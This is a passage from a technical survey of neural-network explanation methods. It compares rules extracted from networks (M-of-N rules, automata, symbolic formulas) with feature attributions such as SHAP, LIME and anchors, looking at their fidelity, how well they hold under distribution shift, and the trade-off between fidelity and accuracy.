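Defenders of rules can reply that plain if-then rules are not expressive enough, as the 210 rules suggest. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense (2020) tried M-of-N rules on deep networks, one layer at a time, and looked for the best trade-off between a rule's complexity and its accuracy. For the final layer, which turns internal signals into class probabilities, compact rules that used as few as 3 of 128 units were often more than 99% accurate. For the internal layers, often no rule was both simple and accurate enough. Odense concluded that rule extraction can explain parts of a network's internal logic but may not be able to explain it in general.

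So a rule language that can express counts helps but doesn't remove the problem, because the good rules for the final layer refer to internal units. If no simple rule describes when those units are active, a person can follow the last step of the computation without knowing what in the image led to it.

We can make the rule language richer still by allowing arithmetic inside the conditions. In *Differentiable Rule Induction with Learned Relational Features* (2022), a condition can be a weighted comparison, such as 0.4x₁ + x₃ > 1. Each condition is either in a rule or not, so that part of the model needs no rounding. The coefficients inside the conditions do need it, because training makes most of them small but not exactly zero. The method drops any coefficient below 2.5% of the largest one in the same condition. This cutoff is much gentler than GLIDR's, but it still uses weights to decide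 which features appear in a rule.

The other reply is to train the network so that its weights end up near 0 or 1, and rounding them loses little. An early example is differentiable inductive logic programming, the system from *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*. Evans and Grefenstette used entropy to measure how spread out its clause weights were, with zero meaning that a single clause has all the weight. On tasks with error-free data, the system reached zero entropy unless training got stuck. To produce a readable program, they kept every clause with a weight above 0.1, a cut-off they call arbitrary. The choice hardly matters at zero entropy, because every weight is then either 0 or 1.

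Training often got stuck on the harder tasks, though. For multiples of three, only 10% of random starting points led to a program that was correct on new numbers. Evans and Grefenstette suggest running the training many times and keeping the run with the lowest training error. They also found that the weights could stay spread out when some examples were mislabelled. In some tasks the spread shrank again when nearly all the labels were wrong. This makes sense because a system trained on "even" with every label reversed learns "odd", which is just as clear a rule. Concentrated weights therefore show that the data fit a clear rule, but not that the rule is correct.

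Forcing weights towards logic can also damage the network. The neural DNF researchers gradually increased the size of δ during training, so that the units behaved more like strict ANDs and ORs. On a set of incident reports with 22 possible labels, the network scored about 0.45 while δ was small, compared with 0.545 for an ordinary network. (The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly added labels.) The neural DNF network's score fell as δ grew past 0.5 and ended at 0.094. Extracting the rules didn't lower the score further, but training had already made the network nearly useless. The researchers suspect that the reports contain few general patterns for rules to capture.

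### Ranking the rules by Shapley value

The two approaches can also be combined. In the workshop paper *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) extracted rules from a network and used feature-attribution methods to decide which rules to keep. They trained one network to classify breast tumours and another to detect diabetes. For each, they fitted a decision tree to the network's outputs and turned the tree's paths into rules. They then recorded which rules fired for each patient and computed Shapley values as in SHAP, using the rules as features.

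| Task | Extracted rules | Rules kept | Network accuracy | Accuracy of all rules | Accuracy of kept rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 14 | 4 | 94% | 89% | 92% |
| Diabetes | 31 | 8 | 77% | 72% | 73% |

Dropping the low-ranked rules made the rule sets slightly more accurate, perhaps because some of the dropped rules conflicted with better ones. The breast cancer dataset has only 569 cases, so a difference of a few percentage points in test accuracy comes from only a few patients.

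Alsowail and colleagues also removed the rules one at a time. Without the top-ranked breast cancer rule, accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. Removing another of the four rules selected by the Shapley ranking made almost no difference. Shapley values and removal tests can disagree when rules overlap, because a second rule still applies to the same cases after the first is removed, whereas Shapley values also count the combinations in which the second rule is absent. They also tried a method that needed less computation and selected rules mainly by the importance of the features in them. For diabetes, it kept 11 rules and was only 66% accurate.

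The reported accuracies are weak evidence of whether the short rule lists still describe the networks. When a network classifies 94% of patients correctly on a yes/no task and the rules classify 92% correctly, the two could agree on anywhere from 86% to 98% of patients. For diabetes, the range is 50% to 96%.

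## Whether an explanation still describes the model on other inputs

Accuracy can't show whether an explanation still matches a network, so the studies in this section compare the two by computer on inputs other than the one explained. A rule can be applied to these inputs directly, but someone must first decide what an attribution implies about them.

People often take a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and an attribution near zero to mean that the feature doesn't matter. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that neither reading is safe in general for SHAP or integrated gradients. They cite a study of cancer trials that relied on the second reading, taking Shapley values close to zero as evidence that certain entry requirements for patients had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

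### Opposite behaviour, same attribution

Their proof uses two properties that both methods have. A method is complete if the attributions for an input add up to the model's output for that input minus its average output over a baseline. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

Three invented models score loan applicants on income alone and interpolate linearly between the scores in the table. Clara earns 40,000, and the baseline is an income of 10,000. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal Clara's score minus the baseline score.

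| Income | 10,000 (baseline) | 30,000 | 40,000 (Clara) | 50,000 | Attribution of Clara's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | +20 |
| Model B | 50 | 80 | 70 | 60 | +20 |
| Model C | 90 | 60 | 70 | 80 | −20 |

A raise would help Clara under model A and hurt her under model B, but her income has the same attribution in both. Models A and C treat everyone earning between 30,000 and 50,000 identically, but their attributions for income have opposite signs. The attribution depends on the score at the baseline, which doesn't affect what a raise would do for Clara. The example extends to models with many features because, by linearity, adding separate functions of age or savings to the score doesn't change the attribution of income.

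The theorem covers every possible way of reading the number. Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls with a feature near a given input. Let specificity be the probability that they correctly say "rises", and sensitivity the probability that they correctly say "falls", each for the model on which their method of reading does worst. Then for any complete and linear attribution method,

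specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no way of interpreting the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing. The same holds for any other pair of local behaviours, such as "changes the output" and "makes no difference".

The theorem requires that the feature can vary around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the range the question is about, as 10,000 lies outside 30,000 to 50,000. It also requires a class of models rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough, but purely linear models aren't. In the loan network from the first section, for example, Anna's attribution for home ownership was −0.5, and her value was 0.5 below the average. Dividing the attribution by her difference from the average gives the weight of 1, which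 describes the effect of owning a home for every applicant.

### Attributions from trained networks

A worst-case theorem shows that misleading models exist, but not that training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded whether the output was higher on average after an increase or a decrease. They then tested whether the attribution predicted this result and, in a second task, whether it predicted if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

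SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, simpler methods sometimes did much better, including LIME and the plain gradient (the slope of the output at the input). These methods use only the model's behaviour near the input, so a distant baseline can't distort their results. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. The image test was perhaps harsh, since it evaluated single pixels and people usually look at whole regions of an attribution map.

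The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model. To find out whether a feature matters near an input, one can try n random values of it and see whether the output ever changes by more than ε. This test never raises a false alarm, and the probability that it detects a real effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is how far the feature may move and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries are enough for a probability above 90%. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features, though, and testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 queries.

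This is strong evidence against using SHAP or integrated gradients to predict what a network will do on nearby inputs. It doesn't show that rules are better, because the theorem doesn't cover them. A rule that correctly described a model's behaviour for incomes from 30,000 to 50,000 would distinguish model A from model B, but finding it would require querying the models in that range, which is already the proposed remedy.

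### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Correlated features cause a different problem for attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, preprint, May 2026) argues that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete (ranking every pair) all at once. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another run with different random numbers may produce one that relies more on the ratio. A ranking that stays the same for both models is then wrong about one of them. The solution is to declare the two features tied, which Caraker and colleagues do by averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models.

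This core argument is short enough to check by hand. The empirical claims need more caution, such as the survey finding that 68% of 77 public datasets gave unstable rankings. The three researchers have no institutional affiliation, and they misdescribe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP has both. They also report that proof-checking software verified their theorems, but such software confirms only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions.

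Each ranking may be right about the model it came from, so the instability doesn't imply a failure of fidelity either. Rules would probably have the same problem, because a rule extracted from the first model would include income and one from the second would include the debt ratio.

### Rules that state where they apply

Ribeiro and colleagues developed anchors, the single-prediction rules from the first section, to address a weakness in their earlier method, LIME. A network that judged the sentiment of film reviews classified "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME gave the word "not" a positive weight. Someone who applied that weight to a review containing "not good" would wrongly expect "not" to make a positive prediction more likely, because LIME's explanation doesn't show which inputs the weight applies to. The anchor for the same prediction is the pair of words "not" and "bad".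 The network almost always outputs "positive" for reviews that contain both words, and the rule makes no prediction about other reviews.

More exactly, a rule A is an anchor for an input x if x meets its conditions and

E_{z ∼ D(z|A)}[1(f(z) = f(x))] ≥ τ

Here f is the model, D(z|A) is a distribution of altered copies z that still meet the rule's conditions, and the left side is the share of those copies for which the model gives the same output as for x. Ribeiro and colleagues set the target τ at 0.95. For the film review, the altered copies keep "not" and "bad" and replace other words with similar words of the same part of speech.

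The search starts from an empty rule, which applies to every input, and creates candidates by adding one condition from the input being explained. It queries the model on altered copies of that input to estimate each candidate's precision, and spends most of its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It keeps the ten best, extends each by another condition and repeats. Among the rules that reach the target precision with high confidence, it returns the one with the largest coverage. The search always finds a rule, because one that lists every feature of the input qualifies, although such a rule explains little beyond that one input.

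Anchors can get close to that extreme. A model gave one man in a set of census records only a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000, and almost any change to his record would have reversed the prediction. His anchor needed nine conditions, although the record had only twelve features. As with the network that needed 210 rules, no short rule is available when the output depends on many small contributions. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a LIME explanation may be more informative in such cases.

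They compared the two methods by applying each explanation to a test set that the search hadn't used. The table gives their results for neural networks. In the LIME precision column, the simulated user applies LIME's weighted sum to every input. In the last column, the user relies on it only when its confidence is above a threshold, chosen so that LIME is as precise as the anchors.

| Task | Anchor precision | LIME precision, applied to all inputs | Anchor coverage | LIME coverage at the anchors' precision |
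|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Reoffending after prison | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Bad loans | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

Anchors were far more precise than LIME applied to every input, but each anchor covered few inputs. When both methods could abstain, neither was clearly better. LIME covered more inputs in five of nine combinations of task and model, and anchors covered more in the other four. However, Ribeiro and colleagues used the test results to choose LIME's threshold, so real users couldn't set it as well. The main advantage of anchors here is therefore that users know when not to make a prediction. Combining several anchors can also cover many more inputs. For a tree-based model of reoffending, the average anchor covered 4.8% of cases, but ten anchors chosen to complement each other covered about half.

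A comparison on credit data looks even more favourable to rules. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) turned LIME explanations into rules and used them to predict which applicants a model would flag, for instance for refusal. On three datasets, the LIME rules flagged 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33% of the applicants the model did not flag (the false-positive rate). The rate for the model's own rules was 0.

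However, the model in this test was itself a set of rules, so the rate of 0 was guaranteed. Adding random extra conditions to its rules also gave a rate of 0, because a stricter version of a correct rule is still correct. Zhong and colleagues wanted explanations that reveal as little as possible, so that a lender can justify a refusal without letting competitors copy its model. If the real rule is "income below 5,000", the lender might cite "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". That explanation is correct for every applicant it covers, but it covers very few. Zhong and colleagues left SHAP out of the comparison because its values don't specify how the features combine, and so don't predict anything about other applicants.

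### A guarantee for the sampled inputs only

The precision of an anchor is an average over altered copies of an input, so it depends on the method used to generate them. Suppose a network flags a hospital patient as high-risk exactly when a blood marker is raised. If the samples are real patient records, the rule "if fever, predict high risk" has a precision of 100% at a hospital where all 200 patients with a fever also have a raised marker. The rule's precision falls to 50% at a second hospital where only 100 of the 200 patients with a fever have a raised marker, although the network hasn't changed.

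Different sampling would have exposed the problem. If the search had taken random records and added a fever to each, only 20% would have had a raised marker, so it would have rejected "fever" and chosen the marker. LIME switches features off separately, so it would also give fever a weight of about zero. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives a similar example with two perfectly correlated features.

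Changing features separately, however, can create inputs that are very unlikely or even impossible. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, point out that a model's behaviour on such inputs may be of little interest, and its training gives no reason to trust that behaviour. They fit a separate model to the distribution of the data and judge an explanation on the inputs that are likely given its features. On black-and-white images of handwritten digits, they found that anchors were overconfident relative to the 95% target.

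Their method maximises the model's average output over those likely inputs, which is easier to compute than the share of those inputs that get the same prediction. The average still gives a lower bound on that share. Suppose the model predicts "yes" when its output is at least 0.5, the output can't exceed 1, and the average is 0.9. If a share p of the inputs get "yes", the average can be at most p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5, so p must be at least 0.8.

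This corrects for unrealistic samples, but it doesn't protect an explanation against distribution shift. "Fever" would still get a perfect score on the first hospital's records. Sampling only realistic inputs makes the stated precision more accurate for familiar data. Separating correlated features makes an explanation more likely to identify the feature the model uses, but no single way of sampling does both.

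### Searching the whole input space for counterexamples

The strictest test is to check whether any possible input meets an explanation's conditions but gets a different output. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested anchors and LIME in this way. They used boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, because exact checks are far faster on these models than on neural networks. They translated each model into a logical formula and used a solver to search for a counterexample.

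One of their models classified animals. For a pit viper, the anchor was "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, so reptile". A toad in the same dataset also meets all four conditions, but the model classified it as an amphibian. Their algorithm finds an exact explanation by starting with all the viper's features and trying to remove each in turn. It drops a feature only if the solver proves that the remaining ones still guarantee the prediction. This left six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

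The next table shows the share of explanations with at least one counterexample. LIME doesn't produce rules, so this test treats the feature values in each LIME explanation as if they were sufficient for the prediction.

| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample | LIME explanations with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 61.3% |
| Loans | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Reoffending after prison | 99.4% | 94.1% |
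| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% |

Anchors failed more often than LIME on four of the five datasets. This may be because the anchor search favours short rules and stops when it reaches its target, and a rule with fewer conditions allows more counterexamples.

These figures are compatible with the earlier precision scores, though they look much worse. Ribeiro and colleagues found that anchors for boosted trees had an average precision of 94.8% on the first reoffending dataset. A rule that is right 95% of the time will almost always have a counterexample somewhere, and the solver has to find only one to show that the rule can fail, even if no real person resembles it. Anchors aren't meant to hold in every case, so the audit doesn't show that they miss their target, but it does show that anyone who reads an anchor as a guarantee will usually be mistaken.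 The six-condition rule for the viper, unlike the anchor, holds for every possible animal, so rules differ from one another as much as they differ from attributions.

### Fidelity in another state, school district or county

Lakkaraju and colleagues measured what happens to fidelity when the inputs really change, which none of the tests above did. They used records of about 31,000 defendants released on bail in two US states, 19,000 students in two school districts and 22,000 patients in two Californian counties. For each dataset, they created explanations of a five-layer network using records from one state, district or county and measured fidelity on records from the other.

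Lakkaraju and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to describe the whole network by choosing a few representative inputs, keeping the linear model for each, and applying to every new input the linear model from the nearest representative input. MUSE, an earlier method that Lakkaraju co-developed, describes the network with a set of rules. The researchers kept the explanations similar in size.

They also trained explanations to withstand shifts. For each input x, this method looks for a small change δ to a few features that makes the explanation E disagree most with the model B, and then adjusts E to reduce that disagreement:

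E = argmin over E of the average over x of max over δ of loss(E(x + δ), B(x + δ))

In the hospital example, changing the marker while keeping the fever the same would change the network's output but not the fever rule's prediction, so training would penalise that rule. The method works for linear models and rules, but for rules it tries a random sample of changes rather than the worst one. Each cell below gives fidelity on the original group, then on the other group.

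| Explanation | Form | Bail | School | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | linear | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | linear | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | rules | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| Robust training, several linear models | linear | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
| Robust training, several rule sets | rules | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

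Among the standard methods, MUSE, which produces rules, lost the most fidelity: 21% to 23%, compared with 12% to 19% for LIME and SHAP. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that this is because MUSE relies entirely on the training data, whereas LIME and SHAP also query the network on altered inputs. If so, the larger loss is due to how MUSE finds its rules rather than to the use of rules.

The robust explanations support this view, since their fidelity fell by at most about 7%, whether they were rules or linear models. They also allow a fairer comparison of the two, because both were trained with the same objective. On all three datasets, the rule sets had higher fidelity on the new group, by two or three percentage points. The rules also had higher fidelity, by one to six points, when Lakkaraju and colleagues used one rule set or one linear model for the whole network. These margins are small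 compared with the gains from robust training, which raised the fidelity of rules on the new groups by 17 to 20 points over MUSE.

This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it gives little support to the claim that rules carry over better because of their form. But the researchers were testing their own method, which protects only against small changes in a few features, and even the best explanation disagreed with the network on more than a fifth of the new inputs. In simulations with larger shifts in the averages, spreads and correlations of the features, MUSE again lost the most fidelity. However, the training labels in those simulations were assigned at random, so the networks had no real pattern to learn.

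Another of their experiments tested internal fidelity, which here means whether an explanation uses the same conditions as the model. They trained a rule set on one group of defendants, treated it as an unknown model, and tried to recover its rules using data from the other group. MUSE recovered 4.39 of the original rules on average, and the robust method recovered 6.25. When the unknown model was linear, LIME and SHAP also produced coefficients further from the true ones than robust training did.

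Lakkaraju and colleagues prove a related guarantee for models with numerical outputs. If the average worst-case disagreement under the allowed changes is at most ε, the explanation predicts the effect of a small change in any single feature to within 2ε on average. SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than guessing on this kind of question, but the robust method can answer it because it checks the model's output after such changes.

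## Whether rules extracted from a network do better than the network on new data

Extracted rules can also replace the network, so we can compare their accuracy on new data. In three lines of experiment from the early 1990s to 2020, the rules sometimes did better than the network, even though they are a simplified copy of it.

### DNA rules without the small weights

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) studies two problems in molecular biology. The first is to determine whether a sequence of 57 DNA letters contains a promoter, a site that starts gene expression. The second is to find splice junctions, the boundaries of the stretches that a cell cuts out when it makes a protein. The biological literature supplied rough rules for both tasks, but they were far too strict. The promoter rules rejected all 106 sequences in the dataset, although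 half contained promoters.

Towell and Shavlik translated these rules into a network, with large weights for the conditions in the rules and small weights for other features that might matter. After training the network on examples, they extracted M-of-N rules. Their method groups each unit's incoming links by weight and gives every link in a group the group's average weight. It then removes the groups that make no difference, retrains the thresholds with the weights fixed, and writes one rule for each unit.

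An earlier paper, Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), illustrates this with a unit that has a threshold of 10.9, three links with weights of about 6.1, and four with weights of about 1.1. Two large links add up to 12.2, which exceeds the threshold. One large link and all four small ones add up to only 10.5, so the small links never matter and the rule is "at least two of the three conditions with large weights".

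Now suppose the threshold is 10. One large link and all four small ones are then enough, so removing the small links changes the output for 2.3% of inputs if the seven conditions hold independently on half of all inputs. This raises accuracy from 97.7% to 100% if the true rule is "two of the three" and the small weights are accidents of the training data, but lowers it from 100% to 97.7% if the small weights reflect real evidence and the network is right. A distribution shift can magnify either effect. If each of the four conditions with small links holds on 90% of later inputs, removing those links changes 24.6% of the outputs.

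The weights alone don't show whether a group of links reflects real evidence or noise. Towell and Shavlik's method keeps a group only if it is needed for at least one training example, much as Lal and Mithal's shortened lists kept only the rules that applied to a training example. With about a hundred examples, many combinations of features never occur, so the method can discard real evidence as well as noise.

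On these two tasks, the method seems to have discarded mostly noise. Towell and Shavlik repeatedly trained on nine tenths of the examples and tested on the rest. The extracted rules made slightly fewer errors than the networks on splice junctions, but the difference was not statistically significant on either task. In their first tests, the rules had been significantly better on both. That advantage disappeared when they changed the training to reduce overfitting (learning accidental features of the training examples), because the networks improved and the rules stayed about the same. Extraction had therefore mainly corrected a fault that better training could also correct.

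Towell and Shavlik found further support in two artificial problems with known rules. The task was to classify 432 imaginary figures by features such as head shape and jacket colour. In the harder problem, a figure belongs to the class if exactly two of six conditions hold. They started each network from a slightly wrong version of the rule and added training examples until it classified all 432 figures correctly. In all but one of the variants for which they report results, the extracted M-of-N rules needed fewer examples than the network to reach perfect accuracy. When the rules were right and the network wasn't, the network still classified all its training examples correctly, and its errors on other figures came from chance correlations among low-weight links. But in seven of the 15 variants of the harder problem, the network couldn't learn even the training examples, and extraction rarely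 found the right rule.

The form of the rules also mattered. Towell and Shavlik extracted plain if-then rules from the same networks by searching for sets of links whose weights exceed the threshold. The resulting rules, over 300 for each DNA task, were significantly less accurate than the networks. M-of-N rules may suit promoters because a promoter works if enough of the possible chemical bonds form between the DNA and a protein. Some of the better rules also kept weights. One promoter rule gives 3.8 points for each match with one pattern and 3.0 for each match with another, subtracts 3.0 for each match with a third, and requires a total above 10. So the comparison is partly between a short list of weights and a network with about 3,000 weights.

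According to the review *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1994), the method works well only on networks built from prior rules, because it needs weights that fall into a few groups. *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1993) used soft weight-sharing, a form of training that pulls weights into clusters, to extend the method to other networks. The extracted rules generalised better than those from C4.5, which learns decision trees directly from data and can convert them into rules.

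This suggests that training a network first can be a good way to find rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are more accurate than the network. Extracted rules that were right on 92% of new cases would do better than C4.5 rules that were right on 90%, even if the network were right on 95%. Shavlik's review describes the open problem as extracting a small, readable version of a network "without losing (much) accuracy", which suggests that he thought a loss of accuracy was more likely than a gain.

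### Automata on longer strings

Extracted rules beat the network most clearly on a task where the true rule was known and exact. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) trained networks to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates its state, a set of internal numbers, after each symbol. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it has only a fixed number of separate states. For example, an automaton that rejects every string containing three 0s in a row needs four states. The first three track whether it has just read zero, one or two 0s in a row. It enters the fourth after reading three in a row and never leaves it.

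Omlin and Giles generated a random automaton with ten states and used it to label the strings. Their networks had eight state units, each with a value between 0 and 1. To extract an automaton, they divided each unit's range into q equal intervals, which split the possible states of the network into q⁸ boxes (6,561 for q = 3). They started from the network's initial state and fed it a 0 and, separately, a 1. Each new box the network reached became a state of the automaton, and they repeated the process from each new state until no new boxes appeared. They then used a standard algorithm to merge equivalent states.

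Different values of q can give different automata. Omlin and Giles tried q = 2, 3 and so on, and chose the first automaton that classified every training string correctly. In their experiments this was also the smallest such automaton.

They trained 25 networks on each of five training sets, which contained the first 50 to 1,000 strings from a list ordered from shortest to longest. The table shows the average share of strings that the networks and automata misclassified. The last column is for larger automata that also fitted the training set.

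| Training strings | Network, up to 15 symbols | Chosen automaton, up to 15 symbols | Network, 1,000 symbols | Chosen automaton, 1,000 symbols | Larger automata, 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 1.63% | 0.10% | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
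| 50 | 57.96% | 39.53% | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

With 1,000 training strings, the chosen automaton was almost perfect on strings of 1,000 symbols, while the network got about one in 22 wrong. Omlin and Giles attribute the network's errors to instability in its internal state. For example, if a unit should stay near 0.9 to record that the string has contained three 0s in a row, but its value falls by 0.01 with each further symbol, it will be below 0.5 after 41 symbols and the record will be lost. Strings of up to 15 symbols would not reveal this fault. An automaton doesn't have it, because its state can't drift. The networks' errors did not increase between 100 and 1,000 symbols, though, so the drift probably caused them within the first 100.

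The last column of the table shows that, with at least 300 training strings, the larger automata were only slightly more accurate than the networks on the longest strings. Most of the gain there came from choosing the smallest automaton that fitted the data, rather than from using an explicit rule. Choosing the smallest works well when a small automaton produced the data.

With 100 training strings or fewer, even the chosen automata misclassified about 40% of strings. Omlin and Giles write that the smallest consistent automaton always outperformed the network, but with 100 training strings its average error on short strings was about the same as the network's. They also mention two methods that make the network's state discrete or clustered during training, whose developers reported that the networks themselves generalised better. As with the DNA tasks, changing how the network is trained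 can provide at least part of the benefit of extraction.

Later work on small formal languages partly confirms the advantage. Ororbia, Xing and colleagues extracted rules from similar networks trained on the Tomita grammars, a standard set of simple languages of 0s and 1s, and found that the rules outperformed the networks in certain cases. But some networks already make no errors on the test strings, so rules cannot outperform them. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, trained networks only on short strings, and the networks often classified every test string correctly, including strings of up to 1,000 symbols.

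### From a graph network to a formula

In physics, the explicit rule is usually a formula. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) extracts formulas from graph networks, which represent objects as points and their interactions as links. For each pair of particles, one part of the network computes a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and another part uses the total to predict the particle's acceleration. This resembles Newtonian mechanics, where the sum of the forces on an object determines its acceleration.

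The network could spread the force over all 100 numbers in a message, so Cranmer and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes most of those numbers towards zero. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for formulas that fit a set of inputs and outputs. Their program generated many candidates and combined the better ones. They chose the formula where added complexity reduced the error by the largest proportion. Finally, they joined the formulas for the separate parts and refitted the constants to the original data.

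For particles connected by springs in two dimensions, the program found this formula for one number in the message:

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the particles, and r is the straight-line distance. Apart from rounding and the tiny constant, this equals (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), which is the correct spring force measured along one direction.

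Extraction didn't always succeed. The spring network predicted almost as well without the penalty (an error of 0.047) as with it (0.045). But without the penalty, the true force accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the network's two most active message numbers, compared with nearly 100% with it. This supports the claim that a network can perform well while its largest elements explain little. For charged particles, the share of variation explained by the true force stayed below 1% even with the penalty.

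The test on new conditions used a simulation of dark matter, which forms clumps called halos. The task was to predict the excess matter around a halo, as a fraction of the average amount, from the positions, velocities and masses of nearby halos. Nobody knew an exact formula for this. Cranmer and colleagues removed the 20% of halos in the densest surroundings, where the excess was above 1, and trained a network on the rest. The formula they extracted had the same form as one they had found earlier with all the data. In outline, it adds up the masses of the neighbours, giving nearer ones more weight, and adjusts the total for the halo's own mass.

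| | Average error on training halos | Average error on the densest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network's error more than doubled on the held-out halos, while the formula's rose by 10%. The formula's error was 28% higher than the network's on the training halos but 37% lower on the held-out ones. This is good evidence that an extracted formula can extrapolate better than its network, but it comes from one split of one simulation. Cranmer and colleagues don't report the network's error on unseen halos from ordinary surroundings, so overfitting, rather than a failure to extrapolate, could explain part of the increase in its error.

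A formula can extrapolate better than a network partly because many networks compute functions made of straight-line pieces, which continue in a straight line outside the training range. Suppose y = x² and the training data covers x from 0 to 3. At x = 5, a good network of this kind predicts about 21, while the formula gives the correct 25. But if the true relation levels off at 9 once x reaches 3, the same training data would lead to the same formula, and its prediction of 25 would be further from the truth than the network's 21. The formula's advantage therefore depends on the same law holding outside the training range.

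### When extraction makes predictions worse

Most of these successes came under conditions that favoured rules. A ten-state automaton labelled the strings, and short rules defined the imaginary figures. The results on promoters and dark matter are stronger evidence because nobody knew the true rule in advance, although both tasks seem to suit the kind of rule the researchers extracted.

In recent results on other tasks, extracting rules has often lowered accuracy, as it did for Alsowail and colleagues' medical networks and for GLIDR. One possible cause is that the task has no short rule, so any short rule set discards real evidence. This may be true of diabetes, and a better extraction method would then have to produce longer rules. The extraction method may also miss a short rule that exists, as happened with the bird classifier, where FastLAS found perfect rules that the extraction step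 had missed.

### Why better rules can be worse explanations

Rules can be more accurate than their network only if they disagree with it. Zhou calls the resulting conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. The gain in accuracy is the share of inputs on which the rules correct the network minus the share on which they replace a right answer with a wrong one. Every such change is a disagreement, so

fidelity ≤ 1 − (accuracy of the rules − accuracy of the network)

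Suppose a network answers 900 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly, and we compare three rule sets extracted from it.

| Rule set | Network's mistakes corrected | Network's right answers spoiled | Task accuracy | Fidelity | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 0 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Cleaner version | 60 | 20 | 94% | 92% | 40% |
| Rough version | 20 | 60 | 86% | 92% | 80% |

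The cleaner and rough versions have the same fidelity, but the cleaner one gives better answers, while the rough one reproduces twice as many of the network's mistakes. The cleaner version is therefore the better replacement for the network, but someone who has to keep the network and wants to know where it fails would learn more from the rough version, and most from the exact copy.

In an extreme case, Omlin and Giles trained networks on 1,000 strings. The networks misclassified 4.59% of the longest strings, while the best extracted automata misclassified 0.02%. If both averages cover the same networks, the automata had a fidelity of about 95.4% but reproduced fewer than one in 200 of the networks' mistakes. The automata describe the language that the networks had approximately learned, but give almost no indication of which strings the networks get wrong.

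The same reasoning applies to numerical predictions. On the densest halos, the dark-matter formula's average error was about 0.053 smaller than the network's, so the two predictions must have differed by at least that much on average. Cranmer and colleagues also refitted the formula's constants to the simulation data rather than the network's outputs, which favours accuracy over fidelity to the network. Zhou would call this rule extraction using neural networks, which aims to find a good model, as opposed to rule extraction for neural networks, which aims to understand the network.

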